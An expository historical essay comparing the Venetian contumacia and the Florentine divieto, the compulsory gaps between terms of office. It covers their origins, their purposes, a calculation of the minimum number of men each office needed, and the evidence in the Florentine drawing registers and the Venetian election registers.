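# Mandatory gaps between offices in Venice and Florence: the contumacia and the divieto

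## What were the contumacia and the divieto, and what were they meant to prevent?

The contumacia and the divieto were compulsory gaps between terms of public office in two Italian republics, Venice and Florence. In Venice, a man who left an office could not hold it again until his contumacia had run out. In Florence, a divieto kept a man from taking office for a time because he or a relative held office already, or had held it recently. Neither rule shut anyone out for good. (The Italian *contumacia* also means default in court, and quarantine. *Divieto* simply means prohibition.)

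Venice's Council of Ten, which looked after state security, changed its members every year, and anyone who left had to wait a year before returning. Even a noble who had joined the day before the renewal could not sit in the next Council, according to Da Mosto (1937), in *Consiglio dei Dieci*. The wait later grew to two years.

In Florence, the divieto typically applied when a man's name was drawn for office while, for example, his brother was sitting in the government. Officials passed him over and drew another name. Clerks often recorded only the divieto, without the reason for it. According to *About this version of the Tratte data*, Brown University's guide to a database of these drawings (*tratte* in Italian), the reason was usually one of three: the man already held another office, he had held one too recently, or a member of his immediate family was in office. The guide estimates that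 in 1430 the divieto disqualified the man drawn in as many as 300 of roughly 1,200 drawings for the city's three highest offices.

The Florentine divieto was broader than the Venetian contumacia. Salmini (2014), in *Il Segretario alle voci*, a study of the notary who administered Venetian elections, defines the contumacia as the time a man had to wait before he could be elected to certain posts again. He could still take a different post. A divieto could bar a Florentine from offices other than the one he had held, and it could apply even to a man who had never held office.

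### Who could hold office, and how they got it

In Venice, office belonged to a hereditary nobility, and being noble meant having a seat in the Great Council. According to Da Mosto (1937), in *L'Archivio di Stato di Venezia*, a law of 1297, usually called the closure, required a court of forty judges to list everyone who had sat in the Council during the previous four years. Those men kept their right to sit if they won at least twelve of the court's votes each year. Newcomers could still get in through a panel of three electors, though later laws made this harder. In 1319 the panel disappeared, and any man whose claim the state attorneys had confirmed could enter at twenty-five. Da Mosto considers the Council truly hereditary only from that point. It had more than 1,100 members by 1300 and over 2,700 at its largest, in the sixteenth century.

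An assembly of that size could not govern, and it mostly elected other people to office. Salmini estimates that about a thousand men a year won a post by the end of the fifteenth century. The Great Council filled some 831 places, 550 in the city and 281 outside it, and the Senate filled most of the rest. The Senate was also the real lawmaker. A steering committee, the College, prepared all the Senate's business. *Venice and the Veneto during the Renaissance* (Knapton, Law and Smith, 2014) notes that the College started as an informal circle of advisers around the doge, the head of state, and became the main executive body during the fourteenth century. The College's six senior members, the savi grandi, set the agenda and served six-month terms. The doge served for life, so no mandatory gap applied to him.

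To hold office in Florence, a candidate had to belong to a guild and, at least at first, practise a trade. From 1293 the city excluded its magnates, the great and mostly noble families. Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview* describes the three highest offices, the Tre Maggiori, as they stood after 1343. The Signoria, the chief executive, had eight priors and a Standard-bearer of Justice, who all served for two months. Two colleges advised it. The Twelve served for three months and the Sixteen for four.

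Nobody ran for these offices. From 1328 a commission voted on the eligible men (the vote was called a scrutiny), officials put the approved names into purses, and when a term was ending they drew names by lot. A man whose name was drawn was "seen", and if nothing barred him and he took office, he was "seated". A divieto could keep a man who had been seen from being seated, but so could being under age, away from Florence or behind on his taxes. He could also have died since the scrutiny, because names sometimes stayed in a purse for years.

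The bar worked differently in the two cities because Venice elected its officials and Florence drew them by lot. When running an election, a Venetian notary checked whether a candidate's contumacia had expired, so the rule limited whom voters could choose. In Florence the divieto applied after a name had been drawn, and if that person was barred, another name was drawn.

### Where the bars came from

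Compulsory gaps between offices are much older than the Venetian or Florentine republic. Mommsen writes in *The History of Rome* that a Roman could not become consul a second time until ten years had passed, and could never serve as censor twice. He thought some such limit was necessary if the one-year term of these "annual kings" was to mean anything. Without one, a magistrate could stay in office indefinitely by winning re-election every year.

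The communes, the self-governing towns of medieval Italy, had a closer model in the podestà. From the late twelfth century, many of them hired this chief magistrate from another town so that he would have no local family or party to favour. He typically served a year, later often six months. Many towns refused to reappoint him straight away, and before he left they held him for a review at which residents could complain about his conduct and officials checked his accounts. Florence's podestà, always a foreigner, headed its courts.

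Applying the same treatment to citizens was a substantial step. A podestà went home when his contract ended, but a prior stayed in the city among his cousins, business partners and debtors, and could expect to be eligible again. The worry about an outsider was what he did during his term, but for a citizen it extended to what he and his relatives might do over several terms. This is presumably why Florence came to take relatives into account.

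The first of these rules is hard to date in either city. For Venice, Salmini counts more than fifty measures on elections between 1253 and 1299, when the procedure was still changing. In the early eighteenth century, officials compiled a digest of the laws then in force. They included none of these measures, and their list starts with a law of July 1305. Rules had accumulated for centuries without anyone making clear which had lapsed. Some form of contumacia probably goes back to the thirteenth-century measures. The Council of Ten, with its one-year gap, began as an emergency commission in July 1310, after a failed conspiracy.

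The first priors of Florence took office in June 1282, but the earliest evidence of a divieto in operation dates from 29 December 1345, when the surviving registers of drawings begin. The rule is almost certainly older. For the decades before 1345, only the names of men who took office survive, so it is impossible to tell whom a divieto kept out.

Short terms with long gaps between them were common in the region. Ragusa (modern Dubrovnik), which Venice had once ruled, went further than Venice or Florence. Its rector, the highest officer of the state, served for one month and could not return to the office for two years.

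### What the bars were for

Historians usually give four reasons for rules like these: to stop a man or family from becoming entrenched in power, to share out honours and salaries, to make collusion harder, and to leave time for an audit. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others, and much of it comes from how the rules were designed and from related laws.

One likely aim was to prevent entrenchment, meaning the same people or families keeping power for a long time, whatever titles they held. Salmini notes that the length of a contumacia depended on how long the office lasted and how sensitive it was. If the only purpose had been to give everyone a turn, sensitivity should not have mattered much. This inference is uncertain, because sensitive offices also tended to be the ones people wanted. Venice also placed limits on families. The Council of Ten could contain only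 one man from each family, which Da Mosto explains as a way to avoid abuses, and in other elections no more than two candidates could come from the same family. In Florence, the divieto itself included a limit on families.

Sharing out offices is the closest to an official aim of these rules. Venetians called the Great Council's power to elect officials and grant pardons "distributive justice", or just "the distributive". They saw an election partly as a way to distribute goods to people with a claim on them. Office was valuable in Florence too, where serving as prior was the highest honour a family could achieve, according to the University of Virginia.

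But not every office was sought after. According to a Venetian law of the 1430s, many nobles were getting friends and relatives to block elections, which left governors stuck in distant towns after their terms ended because no replacement came. In 1455 the Great Council set a penalty for men who won a post and then avoided serving: 200 ducats and five years' exclusion from all offices. For unpopular posts, a mandatory gap must have seemed more like a guaranteed rest, and it made the shortage of willing men worse.

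The aim of preventing collusion is fairly explicit in rules that existed alongside the contumacia. Salmini lists several that were meant to stop cliques from forming in the government of subject territories. The councillors of Cyprus, for example, could not vote in the election of the island's lieutenant, with whom they would work. A gap between terms also hinders collusion, though less directly, by breaking up a group of colleagues before they have sat together for long.

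Bars could also create the factions they were meant to prevent. In the mid-fifteenth century the Council of Ten feared that men it had put on trial, and their kin, would take revenge. It barred them from taking part in later proceedings against the men who had conducted those trials, or against those men's relatives, and it kept widening the circle of kin covered by the bar. According to Knapton and colleagues, the Ten then realised that they were hardening the divisions they feared, and in 1458 they severely limited the practice.

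Time for an audit is the least convincing explanation for the gaps, and was more likely a useful side effect. The explanation makes good sense for the podestà, whom a town could hold until it had seen his books. Venice did have standing officials who reviewed accounts, and Florence refused office to men who owed tax. But a contumacia covered only the post a man had just left, so he could take another office the next day even if auditors were still going through his papers.

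### How many men an office needs

A mandatory gap forces an office to draw on more people than it has seats. The number of extra people needed can be calculated, and it differs greatly between Venice and Florence.

Call the number of seats *s*, the length of a term *t* and the gap *g*. A man who takes a seat today serves for *t* and then waits for *g*, so he cannot start another term until *t* + *g* has passed. During that time each seat goes through (*t* + *g*) ÷ *t* terms, and a different man has to serve every one of them. The smallest number of people who can keep the office filled, the minimum pool, is therefore:

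minimum pool = *s* × (*t* + *g*) ÷ *t*

The savi grandi had six seats, and each man served six months and then sat out six, so keeping the seats filled took at least 12 men (6 × 12 ÷ 6). The nine members of the Signoria served two-month terms. Keeping their seats filled took at least 117 men with a two-year gap between terms (9 × 26 ÷ 2) and 171 with a three-year gap (9 × 38 ÷ 2).

| Office | Seats | Term | Gap | Minimum pool |
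|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savi grandi, Venice | 6 | 6 months | 6 months | 12 |
| Council of Ten, Venice | 10 | 1 year | 1 year | 20 |
| Council of Ten, longer gap | 10 | 1 year | 2 years | 30 |
| Rector of Ragusa | 1 | 1 month | 2 years | 25 |
| Signoria, Florence | 9 | 2 months | 2 years | 117 |
| Signoria, longer gap | 9 | 2 months | 3 years | 171 |

(In all of these the gap is a whole number of terms. Where it is not, and all the seats change hands on the same day, the gap has to be rounded up to the next full term. A gap of 25 months for the Signoria would work like one of 26, and the pool would be 126.)

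The effect depends on the length of the gap relative to the term. A savio grande could spend half his adult life in that office, while a Florentine under a two-year gap could be a prior for at most two months in every twenty-six, or one-thirteenth of the time. A dozen Venetians could therefore take turns in the savi grandi's seats for decades without breaking a rule, which no dozen Florentines could have done with the Signoria.

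Real offices needed many more names than the minimum pool. The Tre Maggiori had 150 seats to fill in a year, 54 in the Signoria and 48 in each of the two colleges. In 1430 about 1,200 names were drawn, or about eight for every man seated.

In Florence, restrictions on relatives raised the minimum number of eligible men needed. If a man's time in office barred his brothers and sons for as long as it barred him, three eligible brothers would have counted as one person, and the minimum of 117 men would have had to come from 117 different families. If it barred them only while he was in office, the effect was milder, because only the nine men serving at any one time had to come from different families.

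Moves between offices have the opposite effect, and can make the formula badly misleading. If two Venetian boards each have six seats, six-month terms and a six-month gap, each board on its own needs twelve men. But the same twelve can fill both boards indefinitely, so the pair doesn't need twenty-four. Six men sit on each board, and the two groups trade places every six months. Each man observes his contumacia in full without ever being out of office.

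## How did the Florentine divieto decide who could take office?

A divieto could stop a Florentine from taking office only after he had passed through a long selection process. His neighbours had nominated him, a commission had voted for him, and officials had put his name in a purse, where it might have stayed for decades.

### From nomination to purse

Selection started in the gonfalone, one of the city's sixteen districts, four to each quarter. Each district produced the list of names that the commission voted on in the scrutiny (Klapisch-Zuber 2004, *Les acteurs politiques de la Florence communale (1350-1430)*). Different offices had separate purses.

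The commission rejected most nominees. In October 1343 it considered 3,446 men for the Signoria and approved fewer than a tenth. It approved about 860 out of 5,000 in 1382, 677 out of 6,300 in 1391, and 2,084 out of 6,300 in 1433. The approved list was shortest in the middle of the fourteenth century, with 300 men in 1352 and 526 in 1361. A three-year gap would have required at least 171 men for the Signoria alone. The two colleges also needed members, and brothers blocked one another, so the list of 1352 can't have left much to spare. Older purses were still in use, but the plague of 1348 had killed so many of the men named in them that officials had to open the purses and read out the names to learn who was still alive.

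Established families had an advantage at this stage. According to Brown University's *A Note on Names*, a man could enter the scrutiny as a *benefiziato* (roughly, a beneficiary) if a close relative on his father's side had already come up in a drawing, even if that relative never took his seat. The commission voted on newcomers separately. Being "seen" therefore helped a man's family, which is probably one reason fathers increasingly entered sons who were far too young to serve. Being seen still counted in 1494, when Florence replaced the drawings with elections by a large council of its own, with more than 3,000 members. Any man could sit in that council if he or someone in his immediate family had ever been drawn for the Tre Maggiori.

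The city was supposed to hold a scrutiny about every five years. A ruling group that liked the existing purses could postpone the next scrutiny, and a political crisis usually brought one forward. A new scrutiny did not cancel the old ones, and officials drew from the oldest purses first, so a slip could easily outlast the man it named. A surviving slip from 1431 names Zanobi Strozzi, then nineteen. Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues (2000), in *Online Tratte of Office Holders 1282-1532*, found that his name came up for the Tre Maggiori only once, in March 1472, by which time he was dead.

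### The drawing

Between drawings, the purses stayed locked in the sacristy of the church of Santa Croce. When a term was about to end, officials carried the chest holding the purses to the Palazzo della Signoria and opened it in front of the Signoria and the two colleges. A notary drew names until there was an eligible man for every seat.

Seats among the eight priors were divided by quarter and by guild, so an eligible man could not fill just any seat. After 1343 each quarter supplied two priors. From the end of the 1340s, two of the eight came from the fourteen minor guilds, which organised trades such as baking and locksmithing, and six from the seven major guilds, whose members included bankers, lawyers and wool merchants. The office of Standard-bearer rotated among the quarters, and this rotation determined which quarter supplied the two minor-guild priors.

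When a divieto barred a man from office, his replacement therefore came from the same quarter and group of guilds. A divieto could affect which wool merchant from the Santa Croce quarter became a prior, but the seat couldn't go to a baker or to someone from across the river.

From about 1387, half of the major-guild priors came from a special small purse, the *borsellino*, which held the names of men whom the ruling group trusted. According to Brown University, officials drew fewer names per seat from this purse than from the ordinary major-guild purse. This may be because whoever chose the names avoided men likely to fail the check. The accoppiatori, who filled the purses, later served the Medici. Belloc, Drago and colleagues write in *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* that the family captured the allocation of offices but left the institutions formally unchanged.

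### What happened to the slip

Whether a man who failed the check got another chance depended on what officials did with his slip. Klapisch-Zuber distinguishes passing a man over for a temporary reason from tearing up his slip because someone contested his basic qualifications. Brown University's *RDRAW Codes for the Tre Maggiori and Guild Elections*, a list of the possible results of a drawing, counts 206 cases for the Tre Maggiori in which the only recorded result is that officials destroyed the slip.

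A divieto was temporary, so the slip normally went back into the purse and the man could be drawn again. Boys' slips must also have gone back, or there would have been little point in entering their names.

It is less clear whether tax debtors lost their slips, but they probably did. Florence listed its debtors in a register called the *specchio*, or mirror. Brown's list includes a separate result for men who were entered in the register by mistake and whom officials "put back" (*rimesso*). There are only seven such cases, but the category would hardly have been necessary if every debtor's slip went back anyway.

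Losing a slip did not necessarily end a man's career, because he could have slips in several purses if he had passed several scrutinies, and he could always seek approval again in the next one. A man who took his seat presumably used up his slip too, and then depended on his other slips.

### How long the bar lasted, and for whom

Historians use the word *divieto* in more than one way. Klapisch-Zuber applies it to every temporary obstacle, including youth and unpaid tax. The narrower sense covers only obstacles that arose because the man himself or a relative had held office.

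General accounts usually give a gap of two or three years before a prior could serve again and a shorter one for his relatives, but their figures differ. The city also passed many separate measures about particular offices, so no single set of lengths would cover every office.

| Who held, or had held, office | Effect on the man drawn | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| The man himself, in the same office | He could not succeed himself | For the Signoria, two or three years by most accounts |
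| The man himself, in another office | Officials passed him over | At least until he left that office |
| His father, son or brother | Officials passed him over | At least until the relative left office |
| A more distant member of his lineage | The two could not hold certain offices together | While the relative served |

Officeholders' careers help narrow down the lengths of the divieto. Sepoltuario's *Bellacci, Carlo di Tinoro di Marco di Tinoro*, an entry in the University of Virginia's database of Florentine tombs and families, lists seven terms that Carlo Bellacci served in the Tre Maggiori between 1509 and 1531. The dates show which body he sat in, because each started its terms on a different day of the month. He left the Sixteen in May 1524 and returned in September 1526, after twenty-eight months. He left the Signoria at the end of April 1529 and returned in November 1531, after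 thirty months. A required gap of three years would have ruled out both returns.

This is decent evidence for a gap nearer two years, at least by the 1520s, but it comes from a politically unstable period. The regime changed in 1527 and again in 1530, and the Medici party controlled the drawings before the first change and after the second. Somebody may have waived the rule for Bellacci.

Moving to a different body could be quicker. Bellacci joined the Sixteen in May 1530, a year and a week after leaving the Signoria. Guild offices seem to have been even more accessible. Another man in Sepoltuario finished a term as Standard-bearer of Justice in December 1496 and became a consul of the Wool Guild the following May. Even so, Bellacci spent only about twenty months in the Tre Maggiori over nearly twenty-three years.

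### Who counted as family

Florence applied the divieto both to a man's immediate family and to his wider lineage, meaning people who traced their descent through men to a common ancestor. To apply either bar, officials had to know who was related to whom, and surnames were only a partial guide.

In the tax survey of 1427, 36 per cent of heads of household had a surname, compared with 83 per cent of the entries in Brown University's database of officeholders. Surnames were more common in the major guilds than in the minor ones, and families often acquired them as they became established in office. The Capponi had their first prior in 1287 but did not settle on a surname until the middle of the fourteenth century.

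Clerks identified a man without a surname by his father's name, and sometimes by his grandfather's and great-grandfather's as well. Two men from the same district who were both "di Antonio di Piero" could well be brothers. A missing surname therefore did little to hide a father, son or brother. Cousins were harder to detect, because clerks often left out the grandfather. But the officials did not have to rely on the slip alone, because the Signoria and the colleges together had thirty-seven members from every part of the city, some of whom presumably knew the man or his relatives.

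The surnames of large families could also be confusing. The Ridolfi had three branches in the fifteenth century, all in the same quarter but not all in the same gonfalone, and the clerks wrote "Ridolfi" for every one of them. But they carefully distinguished the Alberti from the unrelated Alberti di Luca. Some of the Niccolini appear as Sirigatti. Michelangelo's family appears sometimes as Simoni, sometimes as Buonarroti and sometimes with no surname, though the recurring first name Buonarrota makes them easier to trace.

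A family could also change its name on purpose. The Tornaquinci were magnates and so could not hold high office. One branch gave up that status, took the name Tornabuoni and became eligible. This got around the exclusion of magnates but probably did little against the divieto, because brothers with different surnames still had the same father, whose name was in the record. For distant cousins, whether the divieto applied probably depended on how the particular measure defined a lineage and whether anyone present wanted to raise the matter.

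### What the registers show

The registers of drawings are the best evidence of how often these bars mattered, and most historians now reach them through the Brown database. David Herlihy, a historian at Harvard and later Brown, had the idea for it in the 1960s. He and his assistants coded most of it in the twenty years before his death in 1991, and his colleagues later finished it. It has 82,174 entries for the Tre Maggiori. Of these, 3,279 concern men drawn from the large council of 1494 as electors, who chose the officeholders and could not take office themselves. Among the rest, these were the most common results:

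| Result | Entries | When the man could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Took his seat | 33,150 | At once |
| Under age | 19,109 | At 30, or at 40 as Standard-bearer |
| Dead | 13,813 | Never |
| Behind on his taxes | 8,324 | Once he had paid |
| Away from Florence for a long time | 2,263 | On his return |
| Unspecified divieto | 836 | When the gap ended or his relative left office |

The table's figure for the divieto, one per cent of all entries, is far too low. Herlihy generally recorded unspecified divieti in the registers up to 1381, but only occasionally after that. The estimated 300 or so for 1430 are missing from the database, which has only 887 entries for that year. About 150 of those entries must be men who took their seats, so roughly 740 men failed for other reasons. With the missing cases added, the divieto accounts for nearly three in ten of that year's failures.

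Brown University estimates the number missing from the whole database at perhaps 30,000. If that is right, the divieto stopped more men than youth or death did. But it would take a hundred years at the 1430 rate to reach that total, and the earlier evidence does not fit that rate very well. Even if all 836 surviving entries belonged to the years from 1345 to 1381, they would come to only about 23 a year. The number is low partly because clerks did not write down every name at first and some of the registers for those decades have gaps. Still, the divieto may have been less common in 1360 than in 1430.

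The final check also removed many people in drawings from 1339 to 1341 for governorships of towns under Florentine rule, a few years before the registers for the Tre Maggiori begin. Klapisch-Zuber found that temporary bars eliminated about 40 per cent of the non-magnates whose names came up, and a third of the magnates. Her percentages also include people barred for tax debts and other obstacles, so they are not directly comparable with the estimate for 1430.

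Herlihy reasonably left out the divieti because he was studying who belonged to the political elite, and a man barred because his brother was a prior that month clearly belonged to it. The editors who succeeded him at first hoped to add the missing cases but later decided he had been right. However, the omission removed most of the evidence needed to study the divieto itself.

The database also omits administrative posts such as the governorships, which makes the remaining cases harder to explain. Herlihy reasoned that the same men were eligible for these posts, and that including them would have made the file unmanageably large. But one of the usual reasons for a divieto was that a man already held another office. If that office was a governorship, the database has no record of it, and nobody can tell from these entries alone whether the governorship or a relative kept him out.

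The losses for the early and late years are different because the information itself is missing. Only the names of men who took office survive for the decades before 1345 and for the years from 1497 to 1512. In the later period, the drawings had stopped, and so had the registers that recorded them.

The editors think officials probably did not use an unexplained divieto as a political pretext for keeping out an opponent, because the accoppiatori managed the purses before the drawing. That seems right about the check itself, but it does not make the rule politically neutral, since anyone choosing names for a purse could work out which of them a divieto was likely to block.

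### The Medici in the purses

The records of the Medici show how seldom a drawing led straight to a seat. Brown University's *Getting started with searching the data file* follows Cosimo de' Medici, who dominated Florence from 1434 until he died in 1464, and two of his grandsons, one also called Cosimo and the other Lorenzo, later known as the Magnificent. These are some of the drawings in which their names came up:

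| Year | Man | Office | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1430 | Cosimo | Sixteen | Seated, but did not finish the term |
| 1436 | Cosimo | Sixteen | Behind on his taxes |
| 1440 | Cosimo | Sixteen | Behind on his taxes |
| 1450 | Cosimo | Sixteen | Seated, but replaced immediately |
| 1454 | Lorenzo | Prior | Under age, at five |
| 1459 | Cosimo the grandson | Prior | Under age, at about three |
| 1460 | Cosimo the grandson | Twelve | Dead |
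| 1465 | Cosimo | Sixteen | Dead |

Cosimo's tax debts look odd, since he headed the richest bank in Florence. The editors suspected a mistake, but they checked the registers and found the entries correct. A second entry from 1430 records that Cosimo did not take the oath, and the editors suggest that he may have been avoiding the Sixteen, whose duties wealthy families found rather menial. If so, his unpaid taxes would have given him a convenient excuse, although barring debtors from office was meant to punish them.

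Lorenzo's name went into a purse when he was four. Each time it came up for the Tre Maggiori, he was too young to serve, but he served as a consul of the merchants' guild in 1482 and 1487. Cosimo's name came up fourteen times in the surviving registers of guild elections, and he took a seat twice, both times as a consul of the bankers' guild. Officials went on drawing his name for that guild until 1480, sixteen years after he died.

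None of the results listed for Cosimo or his grandsons is a divieto, but the rule may still have stopped them. All of these drawings took place after 1381, and Herlihy left out most divieti from those years.

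## How did the Venetian contumacia work from one office to the next?

In Venice, the length of a man's wait depended on the office he had just left. The heads of the Council of Ten waited a month and the savi grandi six months, while senators could return to their seats immediately. A man could hold another post during the wait, so the rules on which posts he could move to mattered as much as the length of the wait.

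Each office had its own gap until 1450, when the Great Council forbade re-election to any salaried office for a period as long as its term. O'Connell (2009) gives this account in *Rulers of Venice, 1332-1524*, a collection of essays on a database of Venetian elections. According to Rando's *Voces, texerae, manus*, a study of how Venice elected its officials, the Council acted because the number of nobles had grown and the older rules no longer gave them equal shares.

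| Office | Term | Gap before the same office | Limit on relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savi grandi | 6 months | 6 months | Relatives could not serve together |
| Ducal councillors | 6 months | Probably 6 months | Relatives could not serve together |
| Council of Ten | 1 year | 1 year, later 2 | One man per family |
| Heads of the Ten | 1 month | 1 month | As for the Ten |
| Senators | 1 year | None | Three men per family |
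| Governor of Verona | 2 years | Probably 2 years | By 1461, no relative of the local bishop |

(The ducal councillors were six nobles who governed alongside the doge. Their gap and the governor's are inferred from the law of 1450, on the assumption that both posts carried a salary.)

Venice generally gave its most powerful offices the shortest terms. The savi and the ducal councillors served six months, a court called the Five of the Peace served four years, and the commander of a castle could stay for five. Once the gap matched the term, the most powerful men also waited the least, though like everyone else they could hold an office only half the time. The rule for the Council of Ten became stricter when its gap grew to two years, because a member could then serve only one year in three.

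The procurators of St Mark, like the doge, served for life and so had no gap. History Walks Venice, a reference site on the republic's institutions, ranks the nine procurators second to the doge in honour, though not in power. They maintained the basilica, protected the property of orphans and saw that wills were carried out.

Senators served one-year terms with no required gap between them, which annoyed the nobles who failed to get in. Some men could attend the Senate while they waited to return to another office. According to Da Mosto's *Senato* (1937), ducal councillors kept their right of entry after leaving office, and governors of Verona and Vicenza gained it when they came home. Returning ambassadors could attend until the next 29 September, when the Senate's new year began.

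### The Council of Ten and the savi grandi

All members of the Council of Ten finished their terms on 28 September, and a man who had served even one day could not sit on the next Council.

Council seats could fall vacant at any time. The Council dismissed anyone who missed three weeks of meetings, and a law of 1311 also made members give up their seats once they had accepted a post outside Venice (printed in Queller, *Two Studies on Venetian Government*, 1977). A replacement who joined in August served a few weeks and was then excluded for a year, or for two years under the later rule.

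Da Mosto writes that members had to be over forty, could not be related to one another and could hold no other office. Each month they chose three of their number as heads, who took weekly turns in charge and brought business before the Council. A head then had to wait a month before serving again. The ten men filled 36 places a year, an average of three or four each, and the wait limited any one man to six. It prevented three members from running the Council all year, though six could have done so by alternating.

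Three of the six savi grandi changed on the first day of October, January, April and July, so three men who already knew what business was pending always stayed. If only twelve men had shared the office, the three who entered in October would have served three months with the July group and three with the January group, but never with the April group, who took office as they left.

The savi had no salary, so the law of 1450 did not set their gap. The usual figure is six months, but the career of Andrea Contarini, a rich noble, does not fit it. O'Connell's list of his offices shows that he became a savio grande around the start of April 1456, January 1457, October 1457, July 1458 and April 1459. New savi took office at each of these times, which are nine months apart. If he served his six-month terms in full, he waited only three months each time.

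Perhaps the gap was shorter in the 1450s, or he left each term early, or someone exempted him. A three-month gap would have reduced the minimum pool from twelve men to nine.

### Moving to a similar office

Venetians rotated between similar offices, as the contumacia allowed. In 1393 the Great Council complained that a few men held the judgeships and advocates' posts in the palace courts, and that they moved from one judgeship to another each year. The Council, as quoted by Rando, wanted more nobles to share the income and to learn Venetian law, which depended more on custom than on statute and which people learned mainly by practising it.

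In 1432 Venice tried to stop such moves by forbidding officials to take an office with responsibilities close to those of their last one. An official in charge of silver, for example, could not move to the equivalent post for gold. This extended the contumacia from a single office to a small group of them. Officials could still move to unrelated posts, but someone had to decide which offices were close enough to count.

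The rules on contumacia also restricted holding two offices at once, even if one was unpaid. The captain of a galley could not also govern an overseas territory, because the two roles might conflict. In 1441 an official struck out Nicolò Lion's election as a state attorney because Lion already had a post at the public loan office.

But there were many exceptions. The savi could hold other offices, and Contarini was both a senator and a superintendent of the grain supply for ten months from September 1443. O'Connell finds it hard to tell from the laws which combinations were legal. The registers do not settle this either, because some of the overlaps in them may be elections that a clerk forgot to cross out.

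### What happened to relatives

Venice mostly limited how many relatives could serve or vote together, whereas in Florence a man's time in office could keep his brothers and sons out. By 1246 relatives could not serve together as ducal councillors, and the ban later covered other boards and embassies. From 1279 no family could have more than three senators. A governor could not serve in a city where his relative was bishop.

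Elections had similar rules. The Great Council drew lots to choose the men who would nominate candidates. A man who drew a golden ball became a nominator, and from 1269 his relatives had to leave the hall as soon as he drew it. Only one member of a family could sit on each nominating committee. When the Council voted, the candidates' relatives also had to leave.

These limits did little to stop one relative from following another into office. In August 1440 the Great Council elected Andrea Contarini to the Senate while his brother Marino, who built the Ca' d'Oro, still had about a month left in his own term. In Florence, a brother in office would have kept Andrea out of the Tre Maggiori.

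Venice once had a rule closer to the Florentine one. Rando finds that by May 1246 the contumacia applied to an officeholder's relatives as well as to him, and that Venice relaxed this in 1349. It is unclear how much of the rule survived, but it had probably stopped mattering by the fifteenth century. O'Connell's count of the reasons clerks gave for cancelling elections includes no case in which a relative had held the office too recently.

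Apart from breaches of the Senate's limit, the registers contain only one election that officials cancelled because of a family tie. Zaccaria Barbaro was elected treasurer of Friuli in 1451, but his relative Iacopo Loredan had probably taken part in the election.

Venice seems to have enforced the Senate's limit strictly. O'Connell's volume checks the Morosini and the Contarini, two of the largest families, from 1438 to 1456. Whenever four or more men with either surname won seats, a clerk had crossed out all but three of them. Venetian nobles all had surnames, which made this check much easier than the ones Florentine officials had to make. Two men called Morosini counted towards the same limit however distantly they were related.

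### Who kept track of the gaps

Two sets of officials checked whether a man was eligible. The notary who administered elections kept a list of when each term ended and which posts were coming up. A man who won an election then had to satisfy the state attorneys that he qualified.

Until the middle of the fifteenth century, no single notary was responsible for tracking when governorships expired. In 1455 the Great Council ordered the College to choose one who would have no other duties, and a week later the College chose Alvise Ruosa. The post later became a lifetime appointment. The same law required the Council to elect governors three months early for nearby posts, four months early for those along the Adriatic and five months early for those beyond it.

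If the notary failed in his duties, he faced dismissal and a fine of 100 gold ducats, which rose to 500 in 1490. According to Salmini, his salary in the late 1520s was only about 89 ducats a year, though he also earned fees.

To apply the contumacia, officials needed to know when a man had left his last office, but the election registers never gave that date. They gave either the date of his election or his first day in office. This hardly mattered for a council with fixed dates, but a governor had to stay until his successor arrived, which could be months after his term had ended.

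Many governors also failed to report when they had started. In 1461 the Senate responded by ordering officials to keep two copies of the register, one in the chancery and one at the Rason Vecchie, an accounts office. The second copy may not have been very safe there, because in January 1456 the notary had handed an officer of the Rason Vecchie a register called "the treasure of the fatherland", and it may never have come back. O'Connell's volume suggests that this was the register now missing for the Senate and the other councils, which leaves a gap of more than thirty years in their records.

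Clerks also had to tell apart men with the same name. From 1402 the Great Council required them to record the father's name at elections, but this did not always prevent confusion. In 1452 two men of the same name won the same post at the German merchants' warehouse, and the notary added a note to the register so that nobody would accuse him of a mistake.

The punishment for breaking a contumacia was usually just the loss of the post. O'Connell counts 20 elections that officials cancelled for this reason. In 16, the man apparently could not prove when he had left the office, and in the other four the clerk wrote that he was "contumax", meaning still within his gap. Nearly all 20 date from after 1438, and the registers contain almost 21,000 elections between then and 1490, so officials cancelled about one election in a thousand for this reason.

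The low number could mean that nobles respected the rule, that nominators and the notary stopped most ineligible men before the vote, or that nobody checked very hard. 20 is also a minimum, because clerks crossed out about 8.5 per cent of the entries, often without giving a reason.

### Dispensations

A noble could seek an exception by petitioning for a *grazia*, or grace. Originally only the doge could grant one, but the power later passed to the councils. A grace could give a man an office without an election, release him from one, shorten his term or delay its start. It is harder to show that councils used graces to cancel a contumacia outright, although releasing a man from office early would have let his gap begin sooner.

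The councils repeatedly tried to limit this power but never succeeded for long. In 1352 the Great Council banned graces for men who owed a penalty for refusing office, and set a fine of 100 lire for any councillor who proposed one. In 1366 it decided to stop granting graces altogether. Yet by 1385 the Senate was complaining that galley captains whose ships lay in Venice were using graces to reserve important governorships for themselves, and in 1450 there were complaints that castle commands were given by grace "every day".

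Graces were most common for minor posts. In 1501 the Great Council found that it could fill by election only 30 to 32 of the 120 to 130 places for young nobles as crossbowmen on ships. The rest had been given by grace, often as poor relief for nobles. Rando also notes that influential men could win supporters by backing nobles' petitions for graces.

### Refusing an office

A noble could face a gap even for refusing an office. A law of 1268 made him wait as long as the office's term before he could hold it, and barred him from the Great Council, the Senate and the Forty (a high court) for the same period. He therefore could not refuse a post and then take it as soon as the timing suited him.

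Fines were more common. In 1315 an ambassador paid 20 soldi di grossi for refusing a mission straight away, but 200 lire if he accepted it and then backed out. By 1358 the treasury was keeping the names of those who had refused on a single loose sheet, and the Great Council noted that anyone could cross out whichever name he liked. From then on, officials had to enter the names in a bound register, along with the date of each payment.

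Some nobles found ways to leave office that did not look like refusals. Under a very old law, an official lost his post if he spent fifteen days outside the city, so men who wanted to lose theirs went away for that long. In 1344 the Great Council raised the time to two months for anyone who wanted to avoid the penalty. Others pretended to be abroad while hiding on Murano, an island within sight of Venice. Some declared small tax debts to disqualify themselves, much as Cosimo de' Medici may have done in Florence. An official could also stop turning up until his superiors dismissed him, which the registers record 86 times from 1453 onwards.

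Between early September and mid-December 1440, Venice elected nine men as governor of Verona, one of the largest cities under its rule, and none of them seems to have served. In *The Rulers of Venice, 1332-1524*, the guide to the database, Kohl, Mozzato and O'Connell (2009) infer from the dates that the first eight probably refused one after another. The ninth, Giovanni Pisani, won a command in Padua almost seven weeks after his election to Verona.

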